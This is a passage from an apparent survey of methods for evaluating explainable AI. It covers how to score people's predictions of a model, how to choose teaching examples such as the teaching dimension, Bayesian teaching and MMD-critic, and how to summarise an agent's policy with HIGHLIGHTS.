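
Here aᵢ is 1 if the predictor is right when given both the input and the explanation, bᵢ is 1 if it is right when given only the input, and each is 0 otherwise.

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak the answer. Without explanations, the predictor gets 40 of those 80 cases right and 10 of the other 20. With explanations, it gets all 80 of the leaking cases right but only 8 of the other 20. The ordinary gain is 88 − 50 = 38 points. The gain is 50 points in the leaking group and −10 points in the other, so the adjusted score, which is the average of the two, is 20 points. You can't tell from the ordinary gain that the explanations that didn't leak the answer made predictions slightly worse.

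The correction made a large difference on a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The predictor matched one model's answers 92.3 per cent of the time when given the model's explanations, and people's answers 90.1 per cent of the time when given explanations the people had written. After the correction, the scores were −1.3 points for the model and 14.7 for the people.

The adjusted score has two weaknesses. It gives equal weight to the explanations that leak and those that don't, however many are in each group, so if 97 per cent of 1,000 explanations leak, half the score depends on the 30 that don't. The check for leakage also counts lucky guesses as leaks. Each question in this study had three possible answers, so even an explanation with no information would appear to leak about a third of the time.

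Hase and colleagues used a language model as the predictor, and three of them repeated its task on 600 examples. In 78 per cent of cases, their results matched the language model's on whether an explanation leaked. Most of the disagreements were leaks that the language model had missed.

### Choosing the changed inputs

In a counterfactual test, the result depends heavily on how the researcher changes the input. If the loan classifier refuses an applicant at 35, it will also refuse her at 36. When most changes are this small, a person can score well by always predicting that the output will stay the same. *Evaluating Explainable AI* prevented this by giving each changed input a 50 per cent chance of keeping the original output. It generated 10,000 random variations of each input and picked one at random from those with the required output.

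For census records, a variation had new random values in one to three fields. For film reviews, a program replaced up to five words with words that occur in similar contexts. For example, it changed the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" to "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two".

The researchers acknowledge that no real review would use such words. They defend the method by saying that the classifier will produce an output for any input, and they wanted to assess all of its possible behaviour. That is reasonable for studying the classifier, but its users will read real reviews. A person may predict its behaviour very well on ordinary sentences but fail on garbled ones. Changes to other kinds of data can also be unnatural. When Mayne and colleagues applied an earlier method to breast cancer records, some of the resulting records made no medical sense.

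One objection to tests that change only one thing at a time is that they can miss how factors combine. Suppose a lender's classifier refuses only applicants who have both a low income and large debts. If a researcher starts with an applicant who has neither and changes only the income or only the debts, the classifier will still approve. The researcher would have to change both to find out whether the user understands the rule.

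If a question is changed too much, it mostly tests knowledge of the model's other beliefs. Mayne and colleagues illustrate this with an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* A model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs two grams and the pea one. The changed question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Even someone who understands the model's reasoning cannot predict its answer without knowing what it believes a dollar bill weighs.

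They solved this by using real records. For a patient in a heart disease dataset, for instance, they looked for another patient in the dataset who differed in at most two features. Both patients are realistic, and two factors can change at once. They also ensured that each set of similar records included a mix of true answers.

This method counts how many features differ but ignores how much each one differs, so raising an applicant's income from 35 to 41 counts as the same size of change as raising it from 35 to 90. Mayne and colleagues first sorted numbers into bands, which removes the smallest changes but also makes it impossible to test exactly where a cut-off lies. Free text has no table of features to compare, so researchers need another way to produce natural variations of a written question.

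### Systems that vary their answers

The calculations so far assume that a system always gives the same output for the same input, as most classifiers do. But a language model's output is often partly random, so its answer to a question can change from one attempt to the next.

Suppose a model answers a question with "yes" 80 per cent of the time and "no" 20 per cent of the time. A person who predicts "yes" will be right 80 per cent of the time on average. Someone who mixes their predictions in the same proportions as the model will do worse, at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Nobody can expect to score more than 80 per cent, however well they know the model, though on a short test a lucky person might. For a whole test, the limit is:

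highest expected fidelity = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxᵧ P(f(xᵢ) = y)

Here P(f(xᵢ) = y) is the probability that the system gives answer y to question xᵢ. The formula takes the probability of the most common answer to each question and averages these probabilities over the test.

The limit also affects normalized gain, which divides the improvement by the distance to a perfect score. If people start at 0.62 and the most they can expect is 0.80, their normalized gain can reach only 0.18 / 0.38 = 0.47. The normalized gain of 0.21 in the earlier example would then be nearly half of what was possible.

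Mayne and colleagues estimated the limit by asking two models the same questions many times and calculating how well a predictor would do if it always knew the most common answer. The estimated maximum normalized gain was 0.78 for Qwen3-32B and 0.91 for Gemma 3 27B. Both actually scored about 0.35, so varying answers accounted for roughly a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and a seventh of Gemma's.

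Researchers could instead ask people to predict the model's most common answer. This removes the limit but changes the question, because a user who asks once may get a less common answer.

### Predictions stated as probabilities

Another option is to let people say how likely they think an output is. The loan officer might say that there is a 70 per cent chance the classifier will approve an applicant. A common way to score such predictions is the Brier score:

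Brier score = (1/n) · Σᵢ (qᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here qᵢ is the stated probability of approval, and oᵢ is 1 if the classifier approves and 0 if it refuses. Lower scores are better. If the officer says 0.7, she scores 0.09 if the classifier approves and 0.49 if it refuses. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

Squaring the differences ensures that people do best by stating what they believe. If the officer believes the chance is 0.7 and says so, she can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 1, she can expect 0.30, which is worse. Without the squares, she could expect 0.42 for honesty and 0.30 for exaggeration, so she would do better by claiming to be certain.

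The logarithmic score also rewards honesty, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the person gave to what happened. A probability of 0.7 scores 0.36, 0.01 scores 4.6, and 0 scores infinity, so one careless answer can dominate a person's average.

Both scores give credit for knowing that a system varies. If a model says "yes" 80 per cent of the time, a person who gives that answer a probability of 0.8 can expect a Brier score of 0.16, while a person who is certain of "yes" can expect 0.20. Right-or-wrong scoring gives both people the same score. But a probability score also depends on how well people judge their own certainty, which varies from person to person and isn't knowledge of the system.

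### Giving credit for near misses

When a system has many possible outputs, most predictions are wrong, but some are much closer than others. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in a larger version of noughts and crosses, where players try to get four in a row on a board of 36 squares. After watching an AI agent play three games, 86 participants predicted four of its moves in another game.

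Ten participants got the first move right, 3 got the second, 3 got the third and 80 got the fourth. The researchers had given eight groups different combinations of explanations, but nearly everyone got the first three questions wrong and the fourth right, and there were no significant differences between the groups.

They then used the agent's own estimates to measure how wrong each prediction was. The agent gave every square a value, its estimated chance of winning minus its estimated chance of losing, and chose the square with the highest value. For each prediction, the researchers calculated:

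loss in value = value of the agent's chosen move − value of the predicted move

They also calculated loss in rank, which is how many places apart the predicted and chosen moves were in the agent's order of preference. Predictions with the same loss in rank can have different losses in value. On the first move, the agent's choice was close, with values of 0.2118 for the best square and 0.2009 for the second-best. Its preference was clearer on the second move, where the values were 0.2438 and 0.2011. Someone who predicted the second-best square each time would have a loss in rank of 1 on both moves, but a loss in value of 0.0109 on the first and 0.0427 on the second.

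On that second move, 62 per cent of participants chose the same wrong square, which the agent had ranked among its best four. Right-or-wrong scoring gave them no credit for this.

It is less certain that finer scoring helps to compare explanations. Using loss in rank, the researchers found one significant difference. On the first move, a group with two particular explanations predicted worse squares than the others (p = 0.042). When they reanalysed an earlier study of a game with only four possible actions, they found no significant difference between explanations on any of their measures. They acknowledge that finer scoring cannot help when a question is so easy or misleading that almost everyone gives the same answer.

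In *Loss in Value*, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues had more success with 69 participants who made 17 predictions about a similar game. They compared two versions of the agent's explanations. With loss in value, they saw noticeable differences on six predictions, but with right-or-wrong scoring they saw a difference on only one. They identified these differences by looking at graphs, so the evidence is weaker than it appears from the counts.

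Still, the pattern has a plausible cause. One version listed the agent's five best options from its previous turn. This helped people on the three predictions where the game was continuing along the same lines, but misled them on the other three, where the latest move had made the list outdated.

Both measures require a system that assigns values to its options. They also give good scores to people who project their own choices onto the agent. A good player who predicts the strongest move without considering the agent will have a small loss whenever the agent plays well. As with balanced tests of classifiers, researchers can reduce this problem by including positions where the agent plays badly.

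### How many answers a test needs

Suppose 200 people answer one question each with an explanation, another 200 answer without one, and accuracy is about 65 per cent. The margin of error for the difference between the groups, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is approximately:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35 / 200) = 0.093

The margin of error is about ±9 percentage points, so a measured gain of 8 points would be compatible with no real gain or with a gain of 17. Narrowing the margin to ±5 points takes about 700 answers in each condition, and ±3 points takes about 1,900. Researchers would need about 550 answers in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement from 62 to 70 per cent.

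These figures hold only if the answers are independent, but in most studies each person answers many questions. Someone who understands the system well will tend to get many of them right, so 200 answers from 20 people usually contain less information than 200 answers from 200 people. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, ten answers each from 20 people contain about as much information as 105 independent answers. With different people in each condition, the margin grows to about ±13 points. Testing the same people in both conditions recovers some of this precision, because differences in their general ability largely cancel out.

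The questions are also a sample. If everyone answers the same 16 questions, recruiting more people will not show whether the result holds for other inputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI* accounted for both problems with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples of people and questions from the data and calculates how much the gain varies. The margins of error were mostly 9 or 10 points for explanation types with about 180 to 220 responses. Most of the measured gains were smaller than that, so the study could not rule out modest benefits from explanations that showed no clear effect.

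### Other ways to draw out a mental model

Prediction tests show where a person's mental model fails but not always why. *Measures for explainable AI* describes several tasks in which people express their mental model directly.

In a retrospection task, people describe their reasoning after they have worked with the system, sometimes while watching a recording of what they did. In a diagramming task, they draw the system's parts and the relations between them. In a self-explanation task, also called teach-back, they explain how the system works as if teaching someone else. All three can reveal a belief the researcher never thought to test. For example, a prediction question about the office screen would not by itself have uncovered the theory that the manager chose the colour.

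These tasks take more work to score, because someone has to transcribe and analyse what people say. The scorer can break a person's account into short statements and count how many also appear in an expert's account. In one example, an expert's explanation of a car's cruise control contains six statements, one of which is that the control unit calculates the car's speed. This method works because an engineer knows how cruise control operates. With a large neural network, researchers can use it to check what people say about the network's inputs and purpose, but not what they say about its rule.

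Asking people to explain a system can also change what they think of it. Self-explanation improves learning, so people who do it before a prediction test may score higher because of the extra practice. If the aim is to measure what people learned from the explanations they were given, it is safer to hold the prediction test first.

The results of different tasks do not always agree. *Measures for explainable AI* cites a 2002 study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict it better, and a 1988 study in which people ran a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. The paper therefore recommends using more than one method. To save time, it suggests giving the slower tasks to a representative group of 10 to 12 people. If the quality of those people's mental models matches their performance, later studies can measure performance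 alone. Hamid and colleagues scored all 69 of their participants on both their written accounts of how the agent worked and their predictions of its moves.

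## Choosing a few examples that teach the system's rule

So far, the loan officer has learned from whoever happened to apply. Someone who can run the classifier could instead choose which of its decisions to show her. In machine teaching, a teacher knows what conclusion the learner should reach and looks for a small set of examples that will lead to it. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares this to sending a message in code. The rule is the message, the examples are the encoded message, and the learner's way of drawing conclusions is the decoder.

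Examples are useful when the teacher cannot state the rule. A geologist may know exactly where the boundary between two kinds of rock lies but have to teach it by showing students samples. Perhaps nobody can state a learned system's rule, but a teacher can still choose which of its outputs to show.

### Two chosen applicants against nineteen random ones

Suppose 19 people apply, with incomes spread at random between 0 and 100. The officer sees every decision and knows that the classifier uses a single income cut-off. She can conclude that the cut-off lies between the highest refused income and the lowest approved one, and on average that gap is about 10 points wide. The 19 incomes divide the scale into 20 stretches with an average length of 5, but the stretch containing the cut-off tends to be longer than average, because a long stretch is more likely than a short one to contain any given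 point. For n random applicants and a cut-off well inside the scale:

expected gap ≈ 200 / (n + 1)

A teacher who knows that the cut-off is 40 can show the officer just two applicants, one refused at 39 and one approved at 41. That leaves a gap of 2 in which the cut-off could lie. She would need about 99 random applicants to narrow it that far, or six if she could choose which incomes to try and halve the remaining range each time.

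Zhu and colleagues make the same three-way comparison and point out that the teacher needs two examples however narrow the gap has to be. To narrow the gap to 0.2, the officer would need about 999 random applicants, nine tries of her own, or two examples from the teacher.

### The teaching dimension

In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) asked how many examples a teacher needs for a whole class of possible rules. A teaching sequence for a rule is a list of inputs with their correct outputs that fits that rule and no other in the class. The teaching dimension of a class C is:

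TD(C) = the largest value, over all rules c in C, of the length of the shortest teaching sequence for c

The teaching dimension of a class of rules is the number of examples needed to teach the hardest rule in the class, if the teacher chooses the examples as well as possible. If incomes are whole numbers and the officer considers only income cut-offs as possible rules, the teaching dimension is 2, because a refusal at 39 and an approval at 40 leave only one possible cut-off.

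Goldman and Kearns require the examples to work for any learner who chooses a rule that fits them. Otherwise, the teacher and learner could cheat by agreeing, for instance, that the first applicant's income is always the cut-off, and then one example would be enough.

Some simple classes are hard to teach. Suppose the officer knows that a classifier either approves all of 100 applicants or refuses exactly one of them. If it refuses only the 37th, the teacher only has to show her that refusal. But if it approves everyone, the teacher has to show her all 100 decisions, because any applicant she hasn't seen might be the one it refuses. The teaching dimension is therefore 100, one less than the number of rules and the highest possible for a class of 101 rules. Goldman and Kearns proved that whenever a class reaches this maximum, removing a single rule, here the one that approves everyone, lowers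 the teaching dimension to 1.

The same difficulty arises with real systems. One example is enough to prove that a system makes a certain odd mistake, but a few examples can't rule out others.

Finding the shortest teaching sequence can also be difficult. Each example rules out some of the wrong rules, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together rule out all of them. Goldman and Kearns showed that this is equivalent to the minimum set cover problem, and finding an exact solution to that problem becomes very slow as the number of examples grows. Practical methods usually produce a good set that may not be the smallest.

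### When the examples differ in two ways

The applicants with incomes of 39 and 41 are useful examples because the officer knows that only income matters. But if the refused applicant is 30 and the approved one is 60, a user who suspects that the classifier favours older people can explain both decisions by age. She will then wrongly predict approval for a 65-year-old with an income of 20 and refusal for a 25-year-old with an income of 90. She has learned the wrong rule, although both examples are true and she reasoned correctly from them.

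If a learner might think age explains why the classifier approved one person and rejected another, the teacher can choose two 50-year-olds. Those examples could still fit a rule that requires both an income of at least 40 and an age of at least 45. Adding an approved 30-year-old with an income of 41 rules that out.

For some classes of rules, the cost of such precautions is known. Consider rules that approve anyone who meets every condition on a list, where each condition concerns one yes-or-no feature, such as having a high income or owning a home. *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* gives Goldman and Kearns's result for these rules:

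TD = min(r + 2, n + 1)

Here n is the number of features and r is the number that matter. With ten features of which only income matters, three examples are enough to teach the rule. Two are approved applicants with high incomes who differ in all nine other features, which shows that none of the nine is required. The third is a refused applicant with a low income.

Three examples would still be enough if there were more irrelevant features, so a teacher can guard against many wrong ideas at once. But the teacher needs a list of the features the user might consider, and a photograph or a paragraph of text does not provide one the way an applicant's record does.

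### Bayesian teaching

The teaching dimension treats all the rules that fit the examples alike, but people find some rules more plausible than others. Bayesian teaching takes this into account. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe it with one equation:

P_T(x | Θ) = P_L(Θ | x) P(x) / Σ P_L(Θ | x′) P(x′)

Θ is the conclusion about the system that the user should reach. Each candidate x is a set of examples the teacher might show, and the denominator sums over all candidates x′. The learner model, P_L(Θ | x), gives the probability that the user will reach Θ after seeing x. P(x) is the weight the teacher gives x beforehand, perhaps because it is short or easy to produce. P_T(x | Θ) is the resulting probability that the teacher chooses x.

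Suppose the teacher believes the officer is considering three rules. She gives a probability of 0.4 to an income cut-off of 40, 0.4 to an income cut-off of 60, and 0.2 to a rule that approves everyone aged 45 or over. The target is the cut-off of 40. The teacher can choose from four pairs of applicants and gives them equal weight beforehand.

| Refused applicant | Approved applicant | Rules that still fit | P_L(Θ given x) | P_T(x given Θ) |
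|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 20, age 30 | Income 80, age 60 | All three | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Income 20, age 50 | Income 80, age 50 | Both income rules | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Income 39, age 30 | Income 41, age 60 | Income 40, age 45 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Income 39, age 50 | Income 41, age 50 | Income 40 | 1.00 | 0.39 |

In the third row, the officer can rule out the income cut-off of 60, because the classifier approved someone at 41. The target had a probability of 0.4 and the other remaining rule 0.2, so her belief in the target rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.67. The last column shows each value of P_L divided by their total, 2.57.

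A teacher who wants the best pair picks the one with the highest probability, the pair of 50-year-olds. A teacher can also pick pairs at random in proportion to these probabilities, which shows how much worse the next-best pairs are.

The calculation depends on an accurate learner model. If the teacher forgets that the officer might suspect an age rule, the calculation predicts that both pairs at 39 and 41 will convince her completely, so the teacher has no reason to prefer the one with matching ages. But after seeing the other pair, the real officer would still give the age rule a probability of one third. Yang and colleagues argue that every method of explaining AI contains a learner model, even if its designers don't state it, and that stating it lets researchers test it.

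### Countering projection with chosen examples

People tend to predict that an image classifier will label an image as they would. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), Yang, Vong and colleagues tried to counter this tendency with examples chosen by Bayesian teaching. The classifier was a version of ResNet-50, a neural network that labels photographs.

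The participants read that a robot sorts pictures and sometimes makes mistakes. In each of 150 trials, they saw a picture and two categories, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and chose the one they thought the robot would pick. They never learned whether they had been right. The classifier was correct on 50 of the pictures and wrong on the other 100, for which the two options were the true category and the classifier's wrong answer.

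The researchers recruited 656 people online and analysed the answers of 631, after excluding those who had rushed. The 15 conditions differed in whether participants saw the category names or just "Category A" and "Category B", whether they saw examples, and whether they saw saliency maps. These maps show which parts of a picture contributed most to the classifier's answer.

Participants who got examples saw two from each category. To choose them, the researchers tried up to a million combinations for a picture and calculated how likely the learner model was to agree with the classifier after seeing each one:

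P_L = s₁ / (s₁ + s₂)

Here s₁ measures how well the picture fits with the two examples from the classifier's chosen category, and s₂ does the same for the other category. If s₁ is 0.6 and s₂ is 0.1, P_L is 0.86. Examples counted as helpful if P_L was above 0.8.

The saliency maps applied the same idea to parts of a picture. The researchers masked each picture in 1,000 random ways and recorded the network's confidence in its answer each time. They then averaged the masks, giving more weight to those that left the confidence high.

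The main comparison was between 76 people who saw only the picture and the category names and 66 who also saw helpful examples and saliency maps:

| Fidelity | No explanation | Helpful examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Classifier right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Classifier wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |

People who named the true category every time would have scored 100 per cent when the classifier was right and 0 per cent when it was wrong. The group without explanations tended towards this pattern. Explanations made people better at predicting the classifier's errors but somewhat worse at predicting its correct answers.

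Whether this is an improvement depends on how often the classifier errs. It was wrong about two-thirds of the pictures in the experiment, which favours participants who became more suspicious of it. If the percentages in the table held in ordinary use, the explanations would raise fidelity only for a classifier that is right less than about 64 per cent of the time. If the classifier were right 90 per cent of the time, fidelity would fall from about 80 to 75 per cent.

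The other conditions separated the effects of the examples and the saliency maps. Showing examples made no significant difference on average. But when the classifier was right, people with helpful examples predicted its answers better than people whose examples varied in helpfulness. When it was wrong, there was no clear difference. The maps improved predictions of the classifier's errors but worsened predictions of its correct answers.

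The effects also depended on how familiar the categories were. The examples were most useful for unfamiliar categories that the classifier got right, since someone who cannot tell a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier can learn the difference from four photographs. The maps countered projection more when people knew the categories well. In one trial, the classifier labelled a barn as a flagpole, and the map showed that it had given more weight to the weathervane than to the building. A person has to know what barns look like to see that this is a strange way to classify one.

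There are two reasons to be careful about these results. The examples "of varying helpfulness" were spread evenly across the range of P_L, so many of them pushed the learner model towards the wrong prediction. Helpful examples may have a larger advantage over these than over an ordinary random selection. The explanations also leaked information, because the researchers chose the examples and made the maps using the classifier's answer to the same picture participants were asked about. Participants may have followed those hints without learning anything they could apply to a new picture.

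Another weakness was that the learner model was the same kind of network as the target system, which is a reasonable stand-in for people when the network labels a picture as they would. Examples with a higher P_L did lead to better predictions when the classifier was right, but P_L gave no indication of how people would do when the classifier was wrong, which is when projection misleads them most.

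### Typical cases and the cases they miss

A teacher may also want to give users a general picture of a large collection rather than teach a particular rule. One approach is to show typical cases, called prototypes, but people who see only these tend to overgeneralise. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) therefore adds criticisms, which are cases that the prototypes represent badly.

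Their method, MMD-critic, chooses prototypes that resemble the whole collection as closely as possible according to a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For a collection x₁ to xₙ and prototypes z₁ to zₘ:

MMD² = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σᵢⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

The function k measures how similar two cases are. The three terms are the average similarity within the collection, twice the average similarity between the collection and the prototypes, and the average similarity among the prototypes. A low value means the prototypes match the collection well. The value falls when the prototypes resemble many cases and rises when they resemble one another, so the method avoids choosing several near-copies.

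Checking every possible set of prototypes would take too long, so the method is greedy. It starts with none and keeps adding whichever case gives the lowest MMD² until it has as many as the user asked for. Under certain conditions on k, the first term minus MMD² is then at least 63 per cent of its best possible value.

For example, suppose four applicants have incomes of 20, 30, 40 and 80. Let the similarity between two incomes be 1 minus their distance divided by 20, or 0 if they are 20 or more apart. With one prototype, MMD² is 0.375 for 30, 0.625 for either 20 or 40, and 0.875 for 80, so the method chooses 30. If a second prototype is allowed, the method adds 80, which lowers MMD² to 0.125. Adding 20 or 40 would lower it only to 0.25, because both are similar to 30.

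To find criticisms, the method compares how well the collection and the prototypes cover each remaining case:

w(x) = average similarity of x to the collection − average similarity of x to the prototypes

A value of w far from zero in either direction marks a case where the two differ. If 30 is the only prototype, w is 0.25 for the applicant at 80 and −0.125 for those at 20 and 40, so the applicant at 80 becomes the criticism. When the method chooses several criticisms, it also favours ones that differ from one another.

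Kim and colleagues tested this in a small pilot study using photographs of animals. Each question showed six groups, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and asked which one a new photograph belonged to. Participants were right 87.5 per cent of the time when they saw prototypes and criticisms, 75 per cent with prototypes alone, 55 per cent with the same number of random photographs, and 56 per cent with all the photographs. They were fastest with prototypes alone, at about 1.0 minutes per question, compared with 1.4 minutes when they also saw criticisms and 1.9 with all the photographs.

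A few well-chosen photographs seemed to work better than the full set, but the study had only four participants (three, according to Kim's slides). Jitkrittum (2017), who presented the paper to a journal club, listed the number of participants among his questions about it. Such a small study cannot show that criticisms add anything to prototypes. The study also did not test whether participants could predict an AI system, because they were sorting animals into their real groups.

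That difference matters because a user may learn little from typical cases about where a system's rule draws the line. A typical refused applicant might have an income of 20 and a typical approved one 70. From those two decisions, the officer first guessed a cut-off of 50, which was 10 points too high. The applicants at 39 and 41 are far better for teaching her to predict close cases, although they may be the least typical. Prototypes are more useful when the user doesn't yet know what the categories look like.

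The chosen examples can still depend on the system through k. *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes MMD-critic as a form of Bayesian teaching in which k is the learner model. In the experiments with photographs, k compared features extracted by a neural network, so those features determined which photographs counted as typical. A user who notices other features may not see why a photograph is a good example.

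### When the teacher is wrong about the learner

Zhu and colleagues show with a small piece of algebra how a perfect lesson for one learner fails with another. A teacher wants to convey the rule y = 2x and shows one point on the line, x = 1 and y = 2. A learner who fits the line exactly concludes that the slope is 2. A more cautious learner, who pulls every estimate towards zero, calculates:

estimated slope = xy / (x² + λ)

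Here λ is the strength of the caution. If λ is 1, this learner infers from the same point a slope of 2/2 = 1, half the true value.

A teacher who knows λ can compensate by showing x = 1 and y = 4, because 4/2 = 2. But that point isn't on the line, so someone explaining an AI system this way would have to make up an output the system never gave. An honest teacher could get very close with a true example further out, such as x = 10 and y = 20, which gives a slope of 200/101, or about 1.98. Either way, the teacher has to know or suspect that the learner is cautious.

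When the learner is a person, the teacher will rarely know this in advance but can ask questions along the way, which Zhu and colleagues call probing. The teacher shows a few examples, asks the learner to predict a new case, and uses the answer to revise their model of the learner before choosing what to show next.

Suppose the officer has seen the refused 30-year-old at 39 and the approved 60-year-old at 41. The teacher thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that she has inferred an income rule and a 20 per cent chance that she has inferred an age rule. The teacher asks about a 65-year-old with an income of 20. The income rule implies refusal and the age rule implies approval. If she predicts approval, and people give an answer that doesn't match their own rule one time in ten, the probability that she has an age rule becomes:

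0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

The teacher can then correct the mistake by revealing that the classifier refused this applicant. A question about a 65-year-old with an income of 80 would have been useless, because both rules imply approval. So the prediction questions researchers use to test mental models can also guide teaching.

The teacher can also misjudge the learner's memory. The calculations so far assume that the officer remembers every example. If she remembers each one with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others, she will remember both the applicant at 39 and the one at 41 64 per cent of the time. If the teacher shows each of them twice, and each showing gives her a separate chance of remembering, the probability that she remembers both rises to 92 per cent. For a forgetful learner, showing two applicants twice each can work better than showing four different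 applicants once. The timing of reviews can also matter, and Zhu and colleagues include it among the teacher's choices.

The order of the examples can matter too. For one family of simple learning programs, Zhu and colleagues report better guarantees when examples far from the boundary come before close ones. A teacher might likewise show the officer applicants at 20 and 80 before those at 39 and 41, but a result about programs is only weak evidence that this order would help people.

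A learner can conclude more from examples if she knows they were chosen to help her. If the officer and her teacher both rank round numbers as more likely cut-offs, she can infer from 39 and 41 that the cut-off is 40. If their rankings differ, she may confidently infer the wrong cut-off. *On a Combinatorial Problem Arising in Machine Teaching* (2024) lists preference-based teaching, which relies on such a shared ranking, among the models that followed Goldman and Kearns's.

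Teachers can also choose examples without a model of the learner. They can try different sets of examples on different people and keep the set that leads to the best predictions, but this takes many people because each person can learn a rule for the first time only once. Teachers can also let users choose the inputs, although users won't test beliefs they have never doubted. For example, an officer who suspects an age rule can try two applicants who differ only in age, so the teacher doesn't have to guess what she suspects.

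### Choosing what to show about a language model

A language model has endless possible inputs, and its users have no list of features to go through. Two recent studies address parts of this problem, though neither tested chosen examples on people.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked at which of a model's failures are worth teaching. They used two measures for any group of similar questions:

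coverage = errors in the group / all the model's errors

error ratio = errors in the group / correct answers in the group

If a model makes 200 errors and 20 of them are in a group of 60 questions, the group's coverage is 10 per cent (20 of the 200 errors) and its error ratio is 0.5 (20 wrong answers to 40 right ones). A lesson about a group with low coverage prevents few mistakes, and a lesson about a group with a low error ratio warns people away from questions the model usually gets right. The researchers set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, so the model gets at least a third of the questions in each selected group wrong.

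In a collection of school mathematics problems grouped by skill, five groups met this standard for GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, and together contained 37.6 per cent of its errors. Only one group met it for the stronger GPT-4o, and that group contained 11.2 per cent of the model's errors. A GPT-4o user therefore has less to learn, but what they learn covers a smaller share of the model's errors.

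The researchers then taught 20 people about GPT-3.5-turbo's strengths and weaknesses, using written descriptions that an earlier study had generated automatically. Before and after the lesson, the participants said whether they would use the model to answer each of 20 questions. Eighteen participants became better at anticipating the model's failures. The questions were the same both times and there was no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from repetition.

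The results varied by subject. Accuracy rose from 60 to 92 per cent for elementary mathematics, but fell from 64 to 12 per cent for questions about moral scenarios and from 50 to 8 per cent for machine learning. Stringham and colleagues think that participants applied descriptions to questions they did not fit. Given a description such as "linear equations in one variable", the user does not have to infer the pattern, but still has to recognise which questions it covers. Examples might make that easier, particularly if they include some that fall just outside the group.

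In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied what one language model can learn from examples labelled by another. The first model labelled texts according to a written instruction, such as one to identify jokes that end with a surprise. The second received the texts and labels and wrote an instruction that might have produced them. The first model then labelled new texts under each instruction, and the researchers measured how closely the two sets of labels matched.

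Across about 1,200 concepts, the models did best with those that depend on a local pattern, such as the surprise ending, and worst with those tied to identity and social groups, such as "comic voice". There was only limited evidence that adding examples to the instructions helped with the latter. A close match between the two models' labels can also be misleading. If the first model has really been picking out the longer texts, the second can learn that rule and reproduce the labels perfectly, even though the rule and the labels have nothing to do with jokes.

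A person might learn more from such examples than the second model did. For 76 per cent of the concepts that the models struggled to convey, human judges showed moderate to high agreement about which texts fit the concept.

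## Showing how an agent acts over time

The loan classifier decides each application separately, so a teacher can show the officer only two decisions. An agent, such as a driverless car or a program that plays a game, makes a long series of decisions, and each one changes the situation it faces next. Its policy is the rule that gives an action for every situation (or state) it might encounter. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) points out that one second of a car's driving shows little about its policy, and even an hour might show only a traffic jam.

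Even when people can clearly see what an agent does, they may not be able to tell what it is trying to achieve. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car on an empty motorway that keeps to its lane and drives at the speed limit. It would do this whether it prioritised safety or speed, so a passenger could watch it for hours without learning how it behaves when another car is in the way.

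A policy summary is a short selection of an agent's behaviour meant to convey how it acts in general. Some methods select moments when a lot depends on the agent's choice. Others select behaviour that helps the viewer work out the agent's goal.

### Selecting the moments that matter

Amir and Amir's algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, works with agents that estimate how much reward will follow from each possible action. Agents often learn such estimates, called Q-values, through reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The importance of a state is:

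I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. A state is important if the best action is worth much more than the worst. Suppose a driverless car has these estimates:

| State | Best action | Worst action | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty motorway | Keep going: 90 | Slow down: 88 | 2 |
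| Approaching its exit | Take the exit: 85 | Miss the exit: 60 | 25 |
| Pedestrian in the road | Brake: 80 | Keep going: −100 | 180 |

A summary with room for two states would show the pedestrian and the exit, and leave out the empty motorway.

HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent in simulation and calculates the importance of each state it meets. It adds states until the summary is full, then replaces the least important whenever it finds a more important one. Because a single state is hard to interpret without context, it saves a clip of what happened around each one. In Amir and Amir's experiments, a summary had five 40-state clips, each containing the important state, the 29 before it and the 10 after it.

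The most important states may all look alike. If the car meets a second pedestrian, in a state with an importance of 150, HIGHLIGHTS drops the exit and shows two pedestrians. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state only with the most similar one in the summary. It would compare the second pedestrian with the first, leave out the second because 150 is lower than 180, and keep the exit.

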